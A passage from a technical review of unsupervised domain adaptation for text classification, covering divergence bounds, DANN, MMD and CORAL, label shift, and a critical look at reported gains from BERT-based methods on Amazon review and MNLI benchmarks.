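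The proxy A-distance tends to understate the divergence in the theorem. Training may miss the best domain classifier, and the theorem's divergence covers disagreements between pairs of classifiers, which form a richer set than the classifiers themselves. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged that their estimate was a lower bound where the theorem requires an upper bound. A distance near zero means that one classifier failed to separate the domains, but a larger classifier might still separate them.

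### From the bound to DANN

Ganin and colleagues derived DANN from this theory. Minimizing the task loss reduces the source error. The domain classifier estimates the divergence, much as in the proxy A-distance, and the reversed gradient changes the features until the classifier's error approaches 50%. MMD and CORAL use other distances for the same purpose, though the divergence may still be large when the CORAL loss is zero.

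DANN's loss has no term for the joint error J. Ganin and colleagues state that the target error can be low only if J is low, but their method depends on the data to meet this condition. Ben-David and colleagues had ignored J on the Amazon reviews because they judged it negligible. This was reasonable for their features, which were fixed counts of words and word pairs. DANN changes the features during training, so J can change too.

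Lowering the upper bound also does not necessarily lower the error. In the example above, the bound was 25%, but the classifier's real error on kitchen reviews might be 8%. If alignment reduced the half-divergence term from 10 points to 2 and left the other terms unchanged, the bound would fall to 17%, but the real error could still rise to 12% without exceeding it.

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, proved that restricting the features can never raise the divergence or lower the joint error. A classifier on top of φ can use only what φ has kept, so fixing φ leaves a smaller set of possible classifiers. The divergence is a maximum over that set, and the joint error is a minimum over it. If φ maps every text to one point, the divergence is zero, but with balanced classes every classifier is wrong on half of each domain,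 so the joint error J is 100%.

The task loss prevents this collapse, but it preserves only features that help on the source domain. A feature that marks "dishwasher-safe" as praise does not help classify book reviews, but it helps the domain classifier recognise kitchen reviews. The feature extractor can therefore discard it, which lowers both training losses but raises the target error.

Assuming covariate shift does not remove the problem either. Johansson and colleagues point out that even if each text would get the same label in both domains, a feature vector may not, because many texts can share one vector. If φ gives the same vector to a text about an unpredictable plot and a text about an unpredictable oven, that vector indicates praise in book reviews and a complaint in kitchen reviews. In general, covariate shift is guaranteed to hold for the features only if φ is invertible, meaning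 that it loses no information.

### Perfect alignment with every prediction wrong

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which alignment raises the joint error from 0 to 100%. Each text is a single number x. Source values are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are labeled positive. Target values are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are labeled positive. A classifier that labels everything between −½ and 1½ positive makes no errors in either domain, so J is 0.

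If the feature extractor now adds 1 to the source values and subtracts 1 from the target values, both domains are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no method can tell them apart. But a source text at −0.2, which is positive, moves to 0.8, and so does a target text at 1.8, which is negative. The same conflict occurs at every point, because source texts are positive and target texts negative above ½, and the labels are reversed below it. At each point, any classifier is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two error rates always sum to 100%, and a classifier that is perfect on the source gets every target text wrong.

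In the class swap mentioned earlier, positive reviews are at +1 and negative ones at −1 in the source, and the reverse in the target. If both domains are half positive, both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the CORAL loss is zero. MMD is also zero under any kernel, because the two sets of points are identical. The best domain classifier gives every text a probability of 50%, so its loss is 0.693, the value DANN is designed to reach. The source error is zero too, so every training signal is ideal even though every target prediction is wrong.

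The available data are also not always enough to distinguish this failure from a success. In an example by Johansson and colleagues, each point has two coordinates, and the label depends only on the second. For reviews, the coordinates could be length and sentiment. Suppose that all positive reviews are short and all negative ones are long in the source, and the reverse is true in the target. A feature extractor that keeps only sentiment aligns the domains, and its classifier is right everywhere. One that keeps only length also aligns the domains, but its classifier makes no source errors and gets every target review wrong. The two extractors do equally well on labelled source texts and unlabelled target texts, so no score computed from those texts can distinguish them.

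A complete swap is unlikely when training starts from a pretrained language model. BERT fine-tuned on book reviews without adaptation classifies about 92% of kitchen reviews correctly, so a complete swap would require alignment to move most reviews across the boundary between classes. A partial swap, affecting reviews near that boundary, seems more plausible.

*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu et al., 2019) gives conditions that rule out a swap. Each connected group of similar target texts must have a single label and overlap with the source, φ must be continuous, and a gap must separate the two source classes in feature space. A continuous φ cannot split a connected group across the gap, so its target texts stay with the source texts that share their label. Domains that do not overlap fail these conditions, and for text it is hard to say what a connected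 group would be.

### Different class proportions

The class swap can happen with balanced classes. When the proportions differ, some error is unavoidable under exact alignment, whatever the features are.

Let p_S and p_T be the shares of positive texts in the source and the target. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses them predicts "positive" equally often in both. Call this share q. Predicted and true shares can differ only if the classifier makes mistakes, so the source error is at least |q − p_S| and the target error is at least |q − p_T|. Adding the two gives

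ε_S + ε_T ≥ |p_S − p_T|.

Zhao and Gordon (2019) give this proof in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* for classifiers that must treat two groups of people alike. The proof also holds when the groups are domains.

Suppose that 50% of source texts and 80% of target texts are positive:

| Share predicted positive | Least source error | Least target error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
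| 50% | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 65% | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| 80% | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The source and target errors always sum to at least 30 percentage points. Since the task loss keeps the source error low, most of the error is on the target. With a source error of 5%, the classifier labels at most 55% of texts positive, so its target error is at least 25%.

If alignment is only partial, the shares predicted positive in the two domains can differ by up to 1 − 2ε_D, where ε_D is the error of the best possible domain classifier. The lower bound on the sum of the task errors shrinks by that amount. With a domain-classification error of 45%, the two task errors in the example must still sum to at least 20 points. At 35%, the bound reaches zero. Ideal features that contain only the correct label also give a domain-classification error of 35%. The classifier would label positive texts "target" and negative ones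 "source", and would be right for 80% of target texts and 50% of source texts. DANN trains the features to remove this remaining domain signal, which is possible only by mixing up the classes.

Zhao and colleagues proved a related lower bound,

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (D_Y − D_Z)².

D_Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure from 0 to 1, between the class proportions of the two domains. D_Z is the same distance between their feature distributions, and the bound applies only when D_Y is at least as large as D_Z. With exact alignment and proportions of 50% and 80%, D_Y is 0.27 and the errors must sum to at least 3.7 points, a much weaker bound than the 30 points from the elementary argument. In the paper's own counterexample, both domains have balanced classes, so the bound is zero even though the errors sum to 100 points.

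Early experiments fit the elementary bound closely. Wu and colleagues made artificial data with a balanced source and a target in which 90% of points belonged to one class. With exact alignment and a perfect source score, target accuracy could not exceed 60%. DANN reached 59.1%, against 89.4% without adaptation. When the target was balanced, DANN scored above 99% and beat training on the source alone. In adaptation from MNIST to USPS, two sets of handwritten digits, DANN raised accuracy from 66.7% to 78.5% when the target contained all ten digits, but lowered it from 74.3% to 50.0% when the target contained only the digits 0 to 4.

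In Zhao and colleagues' digit experiments, DANN's target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly fell, while its source accuracy kept improving.

### Reweighting and class-conditional alignment

If the class proportions differ between domains, one can match the target features to reweighted source features. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, base this on the assumption of generalised label shift, which says that the features within each class have the same distribution in both domains, while the class proportions may differ. Ordinary label shift makes the same assumption about the texts themselves, which is false for product reviews because people praise books and saucepans in different words. The generalised version requires only that φ gives both kinds of praise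 the same feature distribution.

Each source text gets the label-shift weight of its class, which is the class's share of the target texts divided by its share of the source texts. If 50% of source texts and 80% of target texts are positive, the weight is 1.6 for positive texts and 0.4 for negative ones. In DANN, these weights multiply the domain loss of the source texts, so that both domains have the same class mix in that loss. Features that predict sentiment perfectly then no longer reveal the domain.

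The target proportions are unknown, so the method estimates them from the classifier's own predictions. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of source texts in each class, and calls 74% of target texts positive. Write w₊ and w₋ for the two weights. If the classifier behaves the same way within each class in the target, then

0.45 w₊ + 0.05 w₋ = 0.74

0.05 w₊ + 0.45 w₋ = 0.26.

The solution is w₊ = 1.6 and w₋ = 0.4, which correctly implies that 80% of the target is positive. If the classifier recognises only 80% of positive target texts, it labels 66% of the target positive, and the equations give a positive share of 70%. The estimate thus depends on the classifier recognising each class equally well in source and target, which alignment is supposed to ensure. The equations must also have a unique solution, which they lack if the classifier's predictions are unrelated to the labels, and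 every target class must occur in the source.

Matching the reweighted distributions still does not guarantee that the classes match. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that the classes do match if each one occupies its own region of feature space, the same region in both domains. The class swap violates that condition. In that case the classifier predicts equal class shares in both domains, so the estimated weights are 1 and reweighting changes nothing.

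On image tasks, the method helped most where class proportions differed most. Removing 70% of the source images from half of the classes in several benchmarks increased reweighted DANN's lead over ordinary DANN to between 5.6 and 9.3 points, compared with 1.2 to 2.7 points on the original, nearly balanced data. The absolute scores are optimistic because they are the best test accuracy reached at any time in training, which can't be identified without target labels.

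Another approach aligns the domains class by class, matching positive source texts with positive target texts and negative with negative. The target labels are missing, so these methods use predicted labels, and errors in those predictions carry over into the alignment. CDAN, a variant of DANN, gives its domain classifier the features multiplied by the predicted class probabilities. Tachet des Combes and colleagues extended the Jensen–Shannon lower bound to CDAN, so conditioning on predictions does not by itself avoid the error caused by unequal class proportions.

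Class-conditional alignment also cannot simply be added to the ordinary kind. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), a paper about fairness, includes a proof that when class proportions differ, removing all group information both overall and within each class removes all predictive signal. For two domains and two classes, the reason is short. Let f₊(z) and f₋(z) be the distributions of features within the positive and negative classes, which class-conditional alignment makes the same in both domains. The overall feature distributions then differ by

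(p_S − p_T)(f₊(z) − f₋(z)).

Ordinary alignment makes this difference zero. If p_S and p_T are unequal, then f₊ = f₋, so the features of positive and negative texts are indistinguishable.

Wu and colleagues avoid estimating weights by relaxing the penalty. The relaxed penalty requires only that no region of feature space be more than 1 + β times as common in the target as in the source. If 50% of source examples and 80% of target examples are positive, the ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so β must be at least 0.6. In their artificial data, where the minimum β was 0.8, β = 2 gave 99.9% accuracy for three of the five versions they tried, while β = 0.5 gave unstable results for some. The user must therefore guess how far the class proportions might differ. A large β also allows looser matching, which protects less against source errors that alignment magnifies in the target.

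### Several source domains

With more than one labelled source, theory offers a choice of bounds. Ben-David and colleagues give two, both for a classifier trained on sources with weights α₁ to α_N that sum to 1. Apart from sampling error, the classifier's target error exceeds that of the best target classifier in H by at most

Σ αⱼ ( 2Jⱼ + d(Sⱼ, T) )

in the pairwise version, and by at most

2J_α + d(S_α, T)

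in the combined version, where S_α is the weighted mixture of the sources.

The pairwise bound requires, for each source, a classifier that works on both that source and the target, and these classifiers may differ. The combined bound requires a single classifier that works on both the mixture and the target, but this bound is much smaller when the mixture resembles the target more than any one source does. For example, reviews of DVD players may be closer to a mixture of film and electronics reviews than to either alone. Both bounds take the weights as given.

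Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Multiple Source Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Learning*, remove the weights by planning for the worst source:

ε_T(h) ≤ maxᵢ ε_Sᵢ(h) + ½ maxᵢ d(Sᵢ, T) + J.

J is now the lowest sum of the target error and the worst source error that one classifier can achieve. Suppose a classifier has a 4% error on electronics reviews, and half the divergence between electronics and kitchen reviews is 6 points. Its error on kitchen reviews is then at most 10% plus J. Adding book reviews, with an error of 8% and half the divergence at 15 points, raises the limit to 23% plus J, and J may rise too because the classifier must also suit books. The paper concluded that adding sources does not always help. A higher limit does not prove a worse result, though, and more labelled text can still improve the classifier.

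Unequal class proportions also matter with several sources. If φ aligns the sources exactly, the elementary lower bound applies to every pair of them, even in domain generalisation. The class proportions are known from the source labels, so the sources can be reweighted against each other without estimating them. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggest that label shift may explain why using too many sources hurt performance in the 2017 experiments.

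### Class proportions in the Amazon benchmark

The labelled reviews in the two-class Amazon benchmark are balanced, so the elementary lower bound is zero and label shift between the source and test sets cannot explain failures of alignment. If DANN does worse than plain fine-tuning when transferring from books to kitchen appliances, possible causes include the loss of features that are useful only in the target domain, a partial class swap and unstable training.

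The unlabelled reviews used for alignment can still introduce a label shift. If 80% of them are positive, a classifier with exact alignment and no source errors calls only half of them positive, because half the source reviews are. It therefore misclassifies at least 37.5% of the positive reviews. If it does the same on a balanced test set, its error there is at least 18.75%, compared with an average of about 10% for plain fine-tuned BERT on this benchmark. Balancing the unlabelled reviews would avoid the problem in an experiment, but it requires their labels. In practice, the proportions are unknown and, as Tachet des Combes and colleagues note, may differ more between domains than they do in benchmarks with deliberately balanced classes.

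## The gains reported by the methods' authors

Researchers who introduce an alignment method nearly always report that it beats training on source labels alone, typically by one or two points on the Amazon reviews. The alignment penalty is only one possible cause of this gain. The new method may also start from a stronger pretrained model than the methods it is compared with, train on more unlabelled text, or use settings its developers chose by looking at target accuracy. Most authors publish enough intermediate scores for readers to estimate how much of the gain comes from alignment.

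### Before pretrained transformers

In 2015, Ganin and colleagues tested DANN on all twelve pairs of Amazon domains. They represented each review by 5,000 counts of single words and word pairs, and trained a network with one hidden layer on 2,000 labelled source reviews and 2,000 unlabelled target reviews. The test sets held 3,000 to 6,000 other target reviews. The baselines were the same network without alignment and a linear support vector machine (SVM). Average accuracy over the twelve pairs was:

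| Features | SVM | Plain network | DANN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 76.0% | 76.1% | 76.3% |
| Autoencoder features | 80.2% | 80.3% | 81.3% |

With word counts as input, DANN gained an average of 0.2 points over the plain network. It won on nine pairs, tied on one and lost on two, but a 2.2-point gain on one pair, DVDs to electronics, accounts for nearly all of the average. Ganin and colleagues call the advantage significant because their test gave an 87% probability that DANN was the better method, though the usual standard is 95%.

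The autoencoder learns from unlabelled source and target reviews to restore a text after half of its word counts have been deleted, which resembles the training on hidden words that BERT used years later. Its features raised the plain network's accuracy by 4.2 points, and DANN added about one more. Learning from unlabelled text therefore raised accuracy about four times as much as alignment did. The autoencoder features also had a larger proxy A-distance between domains than the raw counts did, which means the domains were easier to tell apart even though accuracy was higher.

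Ganin and colleagues chose λ and the other settings without target labels, using reverse validation. They trained a classifier from source to target and used it to label the target reviews. They then trained a second classifier on those labels and measured its error on held-out source reviews. A low error suggests that the labels were sensible, but it doesn't rule out that the first classifier swapped the classes completely, since the second could swap them back and score perfectly.

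In the same year, Sun and colleagues tested closed-form CORAL on four of the twelve pairs, using a linear SVM with counts of 400 words as features and 20 random splits of the data. Average accuracy rose from 76.7% to 78.0%, and each pair improved by between 0.8 and 1.7 points. Reweighting the source reviews to resemble the target ones did almost as well, at 77.8%. Three other adaptation methods scored 5 to 14 points below the unadapted SVM.

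CORAL gained 3.9 points on images with features from a fine-tuned deep network. Sun and colleagues suggested that word counts are too sparse and too weakly correlated for covariance matching to help much, and left deep text features for future work. BERT's features are dense, so if they are right, CORAL should help more with BERT than with word counts.

### Adversarial training after extra pretraining

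By 2020, plain fine-tuned BERT outperformed the earlier adaptation methods on the Amazon benchmark, so new methods had to improve on BERT. In *Adversarial and Domain-Aware BERT for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis*, Du, Sun and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT-DAAT, a model they trained in two stages.

The first stage, called post-training, continues BERT's pretraining on unlabelled reviews. BERT predicts hidden words in target reviews, from which it can learn that "bright" in a laptop review more likely describes a screen than the sun. It also learns to tell whether two sentences both come from the target domain or one comes from another domain. The second stage, DANN, fine-tunes BERT on source labels, with gradient reversal on the CLS vector and a λ that rises from 0 to 1.

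The first stage trains BERT to represent differences between domains in its features, and the second trains it to remove them. Du and colleagues argue that the domain classifier can find and remove more of these differences if the features express them clearly to begin with.

They fine-tuned BERT-base with and without each stage on all twelve pairs, using 1,600 labelled source reviews for training and 400 for validation in each of five folds:

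| Starting model | Plain fine-tuning | With adversarial training | Gain from adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 88.25% | 88.56% | 0.31 |
| BERT after post-training | 89.37% | 90.12% | 0.75 |

Du and colleagues report in their introduction a gain of 4.22 points over the best earlier method, which did not use BERT. Plain fine-tuned BERT already beat that method by 2.35 points, so their full method's gain over plain fine-tuning is 1.87 points.

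Adversarial training accounts for 0.31 of those 1.87 points if added first, and 0.75 if added after post-training. Its share is between a sixth and two fifths, and post-training accounts for the rest. The larger gain after post-training fits Du and colleagues' argument. However, the four scores do not separate the hidden-word task from the sentence-pair task, so it is unclear which of the two helped the adversary. Du and colleagues also do not report the spread across the five folds, which matters for a difference as small as 0.31.

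### Keeping the classes apart during alignment

In *Knowledge Distillation for BERT Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Ryu and Lee (2020) found that ADDA, which trains a separate target encoder to imitate a frozen source encoder, breaks down on BERT. The target encoder forgot the sentiment task and classified at random, the degenerate solution that Tzeng and colleagues had warned about. Ryu and Lee's remedy, adversarial adaptation with distillation (AAD), adds a second loss that trains the target encoder to keep giving source reviews the same class scores as the frozen source model while it learns to make target reviews look like source reviews.

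The second loss compares the two models' class probabilities after dividing their raw scores by a temperature t. If the source model gives a review raw scores of 4 for positive and 0 for negative, the probabilities are 98% and 2% at t = 1, but 55% and 45% at t = 20. Training on the true labels would push the target encoder towards 100% confidence on every source review, whereas distillation only trains it to match the source model's confidence, which leaves it more freedom to adapt.

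AAD includes no extra pretraining on target text. Its target encoder starts as an exact copy of the source model, so distillation initially has almost nothing to correct. Any improvement must therefore begin with the adversarial step, which makes AAD the most direct test of alignment among the BERT methods described here.

Ryu and Lee used six domains (the four Amazon ones, IMDb film reviews and airline reviews), which give 30 source-target pairs. For each pair they trained on 1,600 labelled source reviews and 1,600 unlabelled target reviews, with five random seeds. AAD averaged 84.9%, compared with 83.3% for plain fine-tuned BERT. The gain was 0.6 points on the twelve pairs within Amazon and 2.2 points on the 18 pairs that involved films or airlines. Alignment apparently helped more when the domains were further apart.

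The 1.6-point average is probably somewhat too high. Ryu and Lee tried six temperatures and took the headline result from t = 20, which had the highest target accuracy. The other five averaged 84.1% to 84.5%, a gain of 0.8 to 1.2 points. Much of the lead of t = 20 comes from one pair, airlines to films, on which it scored 75.3% and the others scored 65.7% to 70.2%, with standard deviations of about 10 points.

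Two features of the test also favour adaptation. The unlabelled target reviews seem to come from the same 2,000 that Ryu and Lee used for testing, which would make the setting largely transductive. These 2,000 reviews are half positive and half negative, like the source reviews, so there was no label shift to hinder alignment.

Long, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Confused Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, protect the classes in a different way. Their method, DCCL, trains a domain classifier and then makes a small change to each text's word embeddings, in the direction that confuses this classifier most. They call the altered text a domain puzzle. Three further steps use it:

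1. A contrastive loss pulls the features of each text towards those of its own puzzle and pushes them away from other texts in the same domain.
2. A consistency loss requires the same sentiment prediction for the text and its puzzle.
3. The usual task loss trains on the source labels.

Source and target texts both move towards the boundary between the domains, but no source text has to match a particular target text. The contrastive loss never pushes source and target texts apart, because it only compares texts within one domain.

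Long and colleagues ran each experiment five times with BERT-base, on the two-class Amazon benchmark and on the three-class Amazon data. They chose the model to evaluate by its error on source validation data. The table gives average accuracy over twelve pairs for each dataset:

| Method | Two classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 88.74% | 60.74% |
| DANN | 88.91% | 61.56% |
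| MMD | 89.03% | 62.65% |
| Contrastive loss with back-translated texts | not tested | 63.79% |
| Contrastive loss with domain words masked | 90.08% | 65.17% |
| DCCL | 90.48% | 66.68% |

DCCL gained 1.74 points with two classes and 5.94 with three. Back-translation, or translating a text into another language and back, produces a paraphrase in the same domain. A contrastive loss on these paraphrases is not designed to align the domains, but it gained 3.05 points on the three-class data. Contrastive learning alone can therefore produce about half of DCCL's gain on that data. The other 2.89 points may come from confusing the domains, although the two methods also differ in how they alter the texts.

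In an ablation on two of the three-class pairs, the domain puzzles without the contrastive loss improved accuracy by 2.6 points when adapting from electronics to books and by 3.1 from music to beauty products. The contrastive loss added another 2.9 and 5.8 points, respectively.

### Adapters and a missing baseline

Malik and colleagues (2023) trained small adapters inside a frozen BERT-base and used MMD to align the domains at every layer. They tested on two datasets with five domains each, which gives 20 source-target pairs per dataset, and used three random seeds. The first dataset contains Amazon reviews of clothing, baby products, books, cameras and films, with 1,440 training reviews per domain. The second, MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), contains pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.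 Its domains are fiction, government documents, the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides, with 69,600 training examples each.

The baseline is an adapter trained only on source labels. On the reviews, it had an average F1 of 83.72, and the joint adapter with MMD reached 85.16, a gain of 1.44 points. On MNLI, the scores were 74.45 and 74.98, a gain of 0.53. Both joint adapters use target text only for alignment, so the whole gain comes from the MMD penalty and its training schedule.

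About 60% of the gain on reviews comes from the four pairs with camera reviews as the source. The baseline did unusually badly on these pairs, and MMD gained 4.4 points on average. On the other 16 pairs the average gain was 0.7 points, and the joint adapter scored below the baseline on 6 of them.

Malik and colleagues also fine-tuned all of BERT with DANN. On the reviews, its F1 averaged only 49.28 and was below 40 in 9 of the 20 pairs. A classifier that gives every review the same label has a macro F1 of about 33 on balanced data, so the models for those 9 pairs barely distinguished the classes. Malik and colleagues attribute the low scores to DANN's instability with few training examples. But Ryu and Lee's DANN had only slightly more labelled data and averaged 82.7% accuracy, so the settings probably matter too, since Malik and colleagues avoided extensive tuning for individual pairs.

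Their comparison doesn't include plain fine-tuning of the whole model. The only fully fine-tuned models are DANN, domain separation networks (an extension of DANN that also preserves domain-specific information) and a model trained on target labels, which serves as the ceiling. Without a score for plain fine-tuning, readers can't tell whether DANN and its extension improve on it.

The gap carried over to a 2026 paper. Rawhani, Karaboğa and colleagues (2026), in *MixedPEFT*, tested a new method on the same 20 MNLI pairs, also with BERT-base, and copied the scores of the competing methods from Malik and colleagues. They do not report plain fine-tuning either, and they leave out the adapter trained on source labels only. The following table adds that adapter:

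| Method | Part of BERT trained | Use of target text | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, source labels only | small added modules | none | 74.45 |
| Joint adapter with MMD | small added modules | alignment | 74.98 |
| DANN | all | alignment | 75.13 |
| Domain separation networks | all | alignment | 75.53 |
| MixedPEFT | small added modules | language modelling | 76.39 |
| Trained on target labels | all | labels | 79.02 |

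MixedPEFT adapts BERT without an alignment penalty. It first trains its added modules, about 7% of BERT's parameters, to fill in hidden words in target text. It then trains them on source labels and target text together, weighting the two losses equally when the domains have equal amounts of data. An earlier version by the same group finished the language modelling before starting classification and scored 75.44, so continuing the language modelling during classification added almost a point.

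MixedPEFT beats DANN by 1.26 points, but how either compares with fine-tuning all of BERT on source labels is unknown. That baseline would match DANN if it scored just 0.7 points above the source-only adapter.

MixedPEFT leads the joint adapter by an average of 4.4 points on the four pairs whose target is telephone conversations and by 0.7 on the other 16, so those four pairs account for more than 60% of its overall lead. BERT was pretrained on books and Wikipedia. Of the five kinds of text, transcribed speech probably differs most from that material, so training BERT to predict missing words in it would help most there. Alignment helped little on the same four pairs, where the joint adapter with MMD beat the source-only adapter by only 0.6 points.

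### DANN, MMD and CORAL as baselines

When researchers propose a new method, they usually run the older alignment methods for comparison. Those runs provide further evidence on what the basic penalties do for pretrained models. The table shows the difference between each method and training on source labels alone, in points of accuracy or, for Malik and colleagues, F1:

| Experiment | Source labels only | DANN | MMD | Deep CORAL |
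|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, BERT, 12 pairs | 88.25 | +0.31 | | |
| Ryu and Lee, BERT, 30 pairs | 83.3 | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| Ryu and Lee, DistilBERT, 30 pairs | 81.9 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| Ryu and Lee, RoBERTa, 30 pairs | 86.8 | −1.1 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Long and colleagues, BERT, two classes | 88.74 | +0.17 | +0.29 | |
| Long and colleagues, BERT, three classes | 60.74 | +0.82 | +1.91 | |
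| Malik and colleagues, adapters, reviews | 83.72 | −1.81 | +1.44 | |
| Malik and colleagues, adapters, MNLI | 74.45 | −1.29 | +0.53 | |

DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT, and RoBERTa is BERT with improved pretraining. DANN lowered the score in five of the eight experiments, and its best gain was 0.82 points. MMD did better where researchers built their own method around it, as Malik and colleagues did. Deep CORAL raised the score slightly with all three encoders, but the dense features did not bring the larger gains that CORAL's inventors expected from deep networks.

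The developers of a new method have little reason to tune its competitors carefully, so the older methods may perform better than the table shows. Ryu and Lee trained DANN, MMD and CORAL with the settings they used for plain fine-tuning, but gave their own method a separate adaptation stage with a lower learning rate and limits on gradient size. Long and colleagues did tune DANN, and found that it worked best with a very weak penalty. They recommend a final λ between 0.025 and 0.1, compared with 1 in the original schedule. Even then, DANN's target accuracy kept falling if they trained for too long.

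### Questions to ask of a reported gain

A reported gain can be credited to the adaptation method only if the baseline used the same encoder and was trained equally well. In Ryu and Lee's experiments, replacing BERT with RoBERTa raised plain fine-tuning by 3.5 points, more than twice the gain from AAD. Baselines also differ between papers that use the same encoder. Plain fine-tuned BERT-base averaged 85.9% on the twelve Amazon pairs in Ryu and Lee's experiments, 88.25% in Du and colleagues', 88.74% in Long and colleagues' and 89.93% in Karouzos and colleagues'. The differences have several causes, one of which may be the length of text the model reads. Ryu and Lee cut reviews off after 128 word pieces, Du and colleagues after 256 and Long and colleagues after 512.

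The four-point spread is larger than any gain over plain fine-tuning on this benchmark, so scores copied from other papers can mislead. Long and colleagues list DCCL at 90.48% and BERT-DAAT at 90.12%, a score they took from Du and colleagues. But BERT-DAAT gained 1.87 points over its own group's baseline, while DCCL gained 1.74 over its own.

Plain fine-tuning uses no unlabelled target text, so a gain over it combines the effects of the extra text and the alignment penalty. A fairer baseline continues BERT's language-modelling training on the same target reviews and then fine-tunes on source labels. The amount of unlabelled text also varies between studies. Ryu and Lee used 1,600 unlabelled target reviews per pair, Du and colleagues about 4,000 per domain, and Long and colleagues up to 20,000.

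On the two-class benchmark, DANN's gain of 0.17 points over plain fine-tuning could easily be chance. Long and colleagues found an average standard deviation between runs of 0.6 points for plain fine-tuning and 1.3 for DANN. With five runs of each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.64 points on a single pair, and about 0.19 over twelve pairs if the runs are independent. More seeds would not remove the error from small test sets.

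The baseline needs several runs as well. Ryu and Lee report one baseline score per pair, without a spread, and their significance test assumes that score is exact. With five runs, a gain can be significant at the 5% level only if all five beat the baseline, which happens by chance about once in 32 pairs. Their gains were significant on 3 of 30 pairs for DANN and 2 for MMD.

Finally, researchers can use target labels to choose settings even when training uses none. Long and colleagues selected their final models on source data, but they explored the temperature and batch size of their contrastive loss on the electronics-to-books pair, apparently by target accuracy. When to stop training matters most for DANN, because its target accuracy can fall late in training. A researcher who picks the best epoch with target labels will report a gain that a user without those labels may not get.

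## Controlled comparisons with plain fine-tuning

In a controlled comparison, one research group runs plain fine-tuning and the competing methods with the same encoder, labelled text and code, and repeats each run with several random seeds. In several such comparisons from 2020 and 2021, using BERT and related models, domain-adversarial training at best matched plain fine-tuning and sometimes fell well behind it, while further pretraining on target text gave a small but steady gain. Deep CORAL did much better in a 2025 experiment, on a kind of domain shift that seems to suit it.

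### Twelve Amazon pairs with BERT

Karouzos and colleagues trained BERT-base in four ways on all twelve Amazon pairs, with five runs of each:

- Plain fine-tuning uses source labels only.
- Target-domain pretraining first trains BERT to fill in hidden words in the unlabelled target reviews, going through them three times. Plain fine-tuning on source labels follows.
- Adversarial training starts from the same target-pretrained model and fine-tunes it as a DANN.
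- UDALM also starts from the target-pretrained model, but keeps the hidden-word task going during fine-tuning. Each batch has 4 labelled source reviews and 32 unlabelled target reviews, and the loss is 1/9 of the classification loss plus 8/9 of the hidden-word loss.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average deviation between runs | Pairs on which it beat plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 89.93% | 0.65 | |
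| Adversarial training | 87.68% | 1.53 | 0 of 12 |
| Target-domain pretraining | 90.78% | 0.67 | 11 of 12 |
| UDALM | 91.74% | 0.38 | 12 of 12 |

Adversarial training scored 2.25 points below plain fine-tuning, even though it had extra pretraining. The fairer comparison is with the target-pretrained model that skipped the adversarial step. Adversarial training scored 3.10 points below that model, and its error rate was about a third higher (12.3% versus 9.2%). Chance differences between runs can't explain a loss of this size, because with five runs on each of twelve pairs, they give the average difference a standard error of only about 0.24 points.

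Adversarial training lowered accuracy by an average of 3.0 points on the four pairs where plain fine-tuning scored lowest and adaptation had the most room to help, compared with 1.9 points on the other eight. Ryu and Lee's distillation method, by contrast, gained more on distant domains. Adversarial training also varied more from run to run. From DVDs to books, its five runs had a standard deviation of 3.1 points, compared with 0.6 for plain fine-tuning.

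Target-domain pretraining gave a small but consistent gain of 0.85 points over plain fine-tuning. Nearly a quarter of the gain came from one pair, DVDs to electronics, on which plain fine-tuning was unusually unstable. Keeping the hidden-word task during fine-tuning added another 0.96 points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to regularisation, since the second task stops the model from fitting the source reviews too closely. UDALM beat target-domain pretraining alone under all five stopping rules they tried, with average accuracy ranging from 90.98% after one epoch to 91.75% after ten.

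Pretraining on the target domain takes more compute than alignment. It took two hours on two graphics cards, while the final training for one source-target pair took an hour on one card. But pretraining does not use source labels, so one target-pretrained model can serve every source domain.

### How far to trust the adversarial result

Karouzos and colleagues were promoting their own method, UDALM, so they had little reason to make adversarial training look good, but they tuned it more than anything else in the comparison. They reported the best of four settings of λ and had to retune whenever they changed the amount of target text, which they varied from 500 to 14,000 reviews. They did not tune UDALM or target-domain pretraining in this way. Reporting the best of several settings usually favours the method being tuned, so this should have worked against UDALM.

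The three-point loss looks less typical of the method because, in some runs, the domain classifier swapped its answers, labelling source reviews as target and target reviews as source. This gives a high domain loss, which satisfies the adversarial objective, but the domains remain as easy to separate as before. In a correctly built DANN the domain classifier lowers its own loss, so it should soon swap back. The formula in Karouzos and colleagues' paper has the same flaw as the combined objective of Ganin and colleagues, and code that followed it literally could produce this behaviour. Their code may still be correct, because two networks trained against each other can also oscillate.

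Du and colleagues followed nearly the same sequence of steps, but their adversarial step added 0.75 points on the same twelve pairs, while the other recipe's lowered the score by 3.10. The recipes differ in at least two ways. Du and colleagues also trained BERT to tell domains apart during pretraining, and their final λ was a hundred times larger. No one has run both recipes in the same code, so it is unclear which difference matters.

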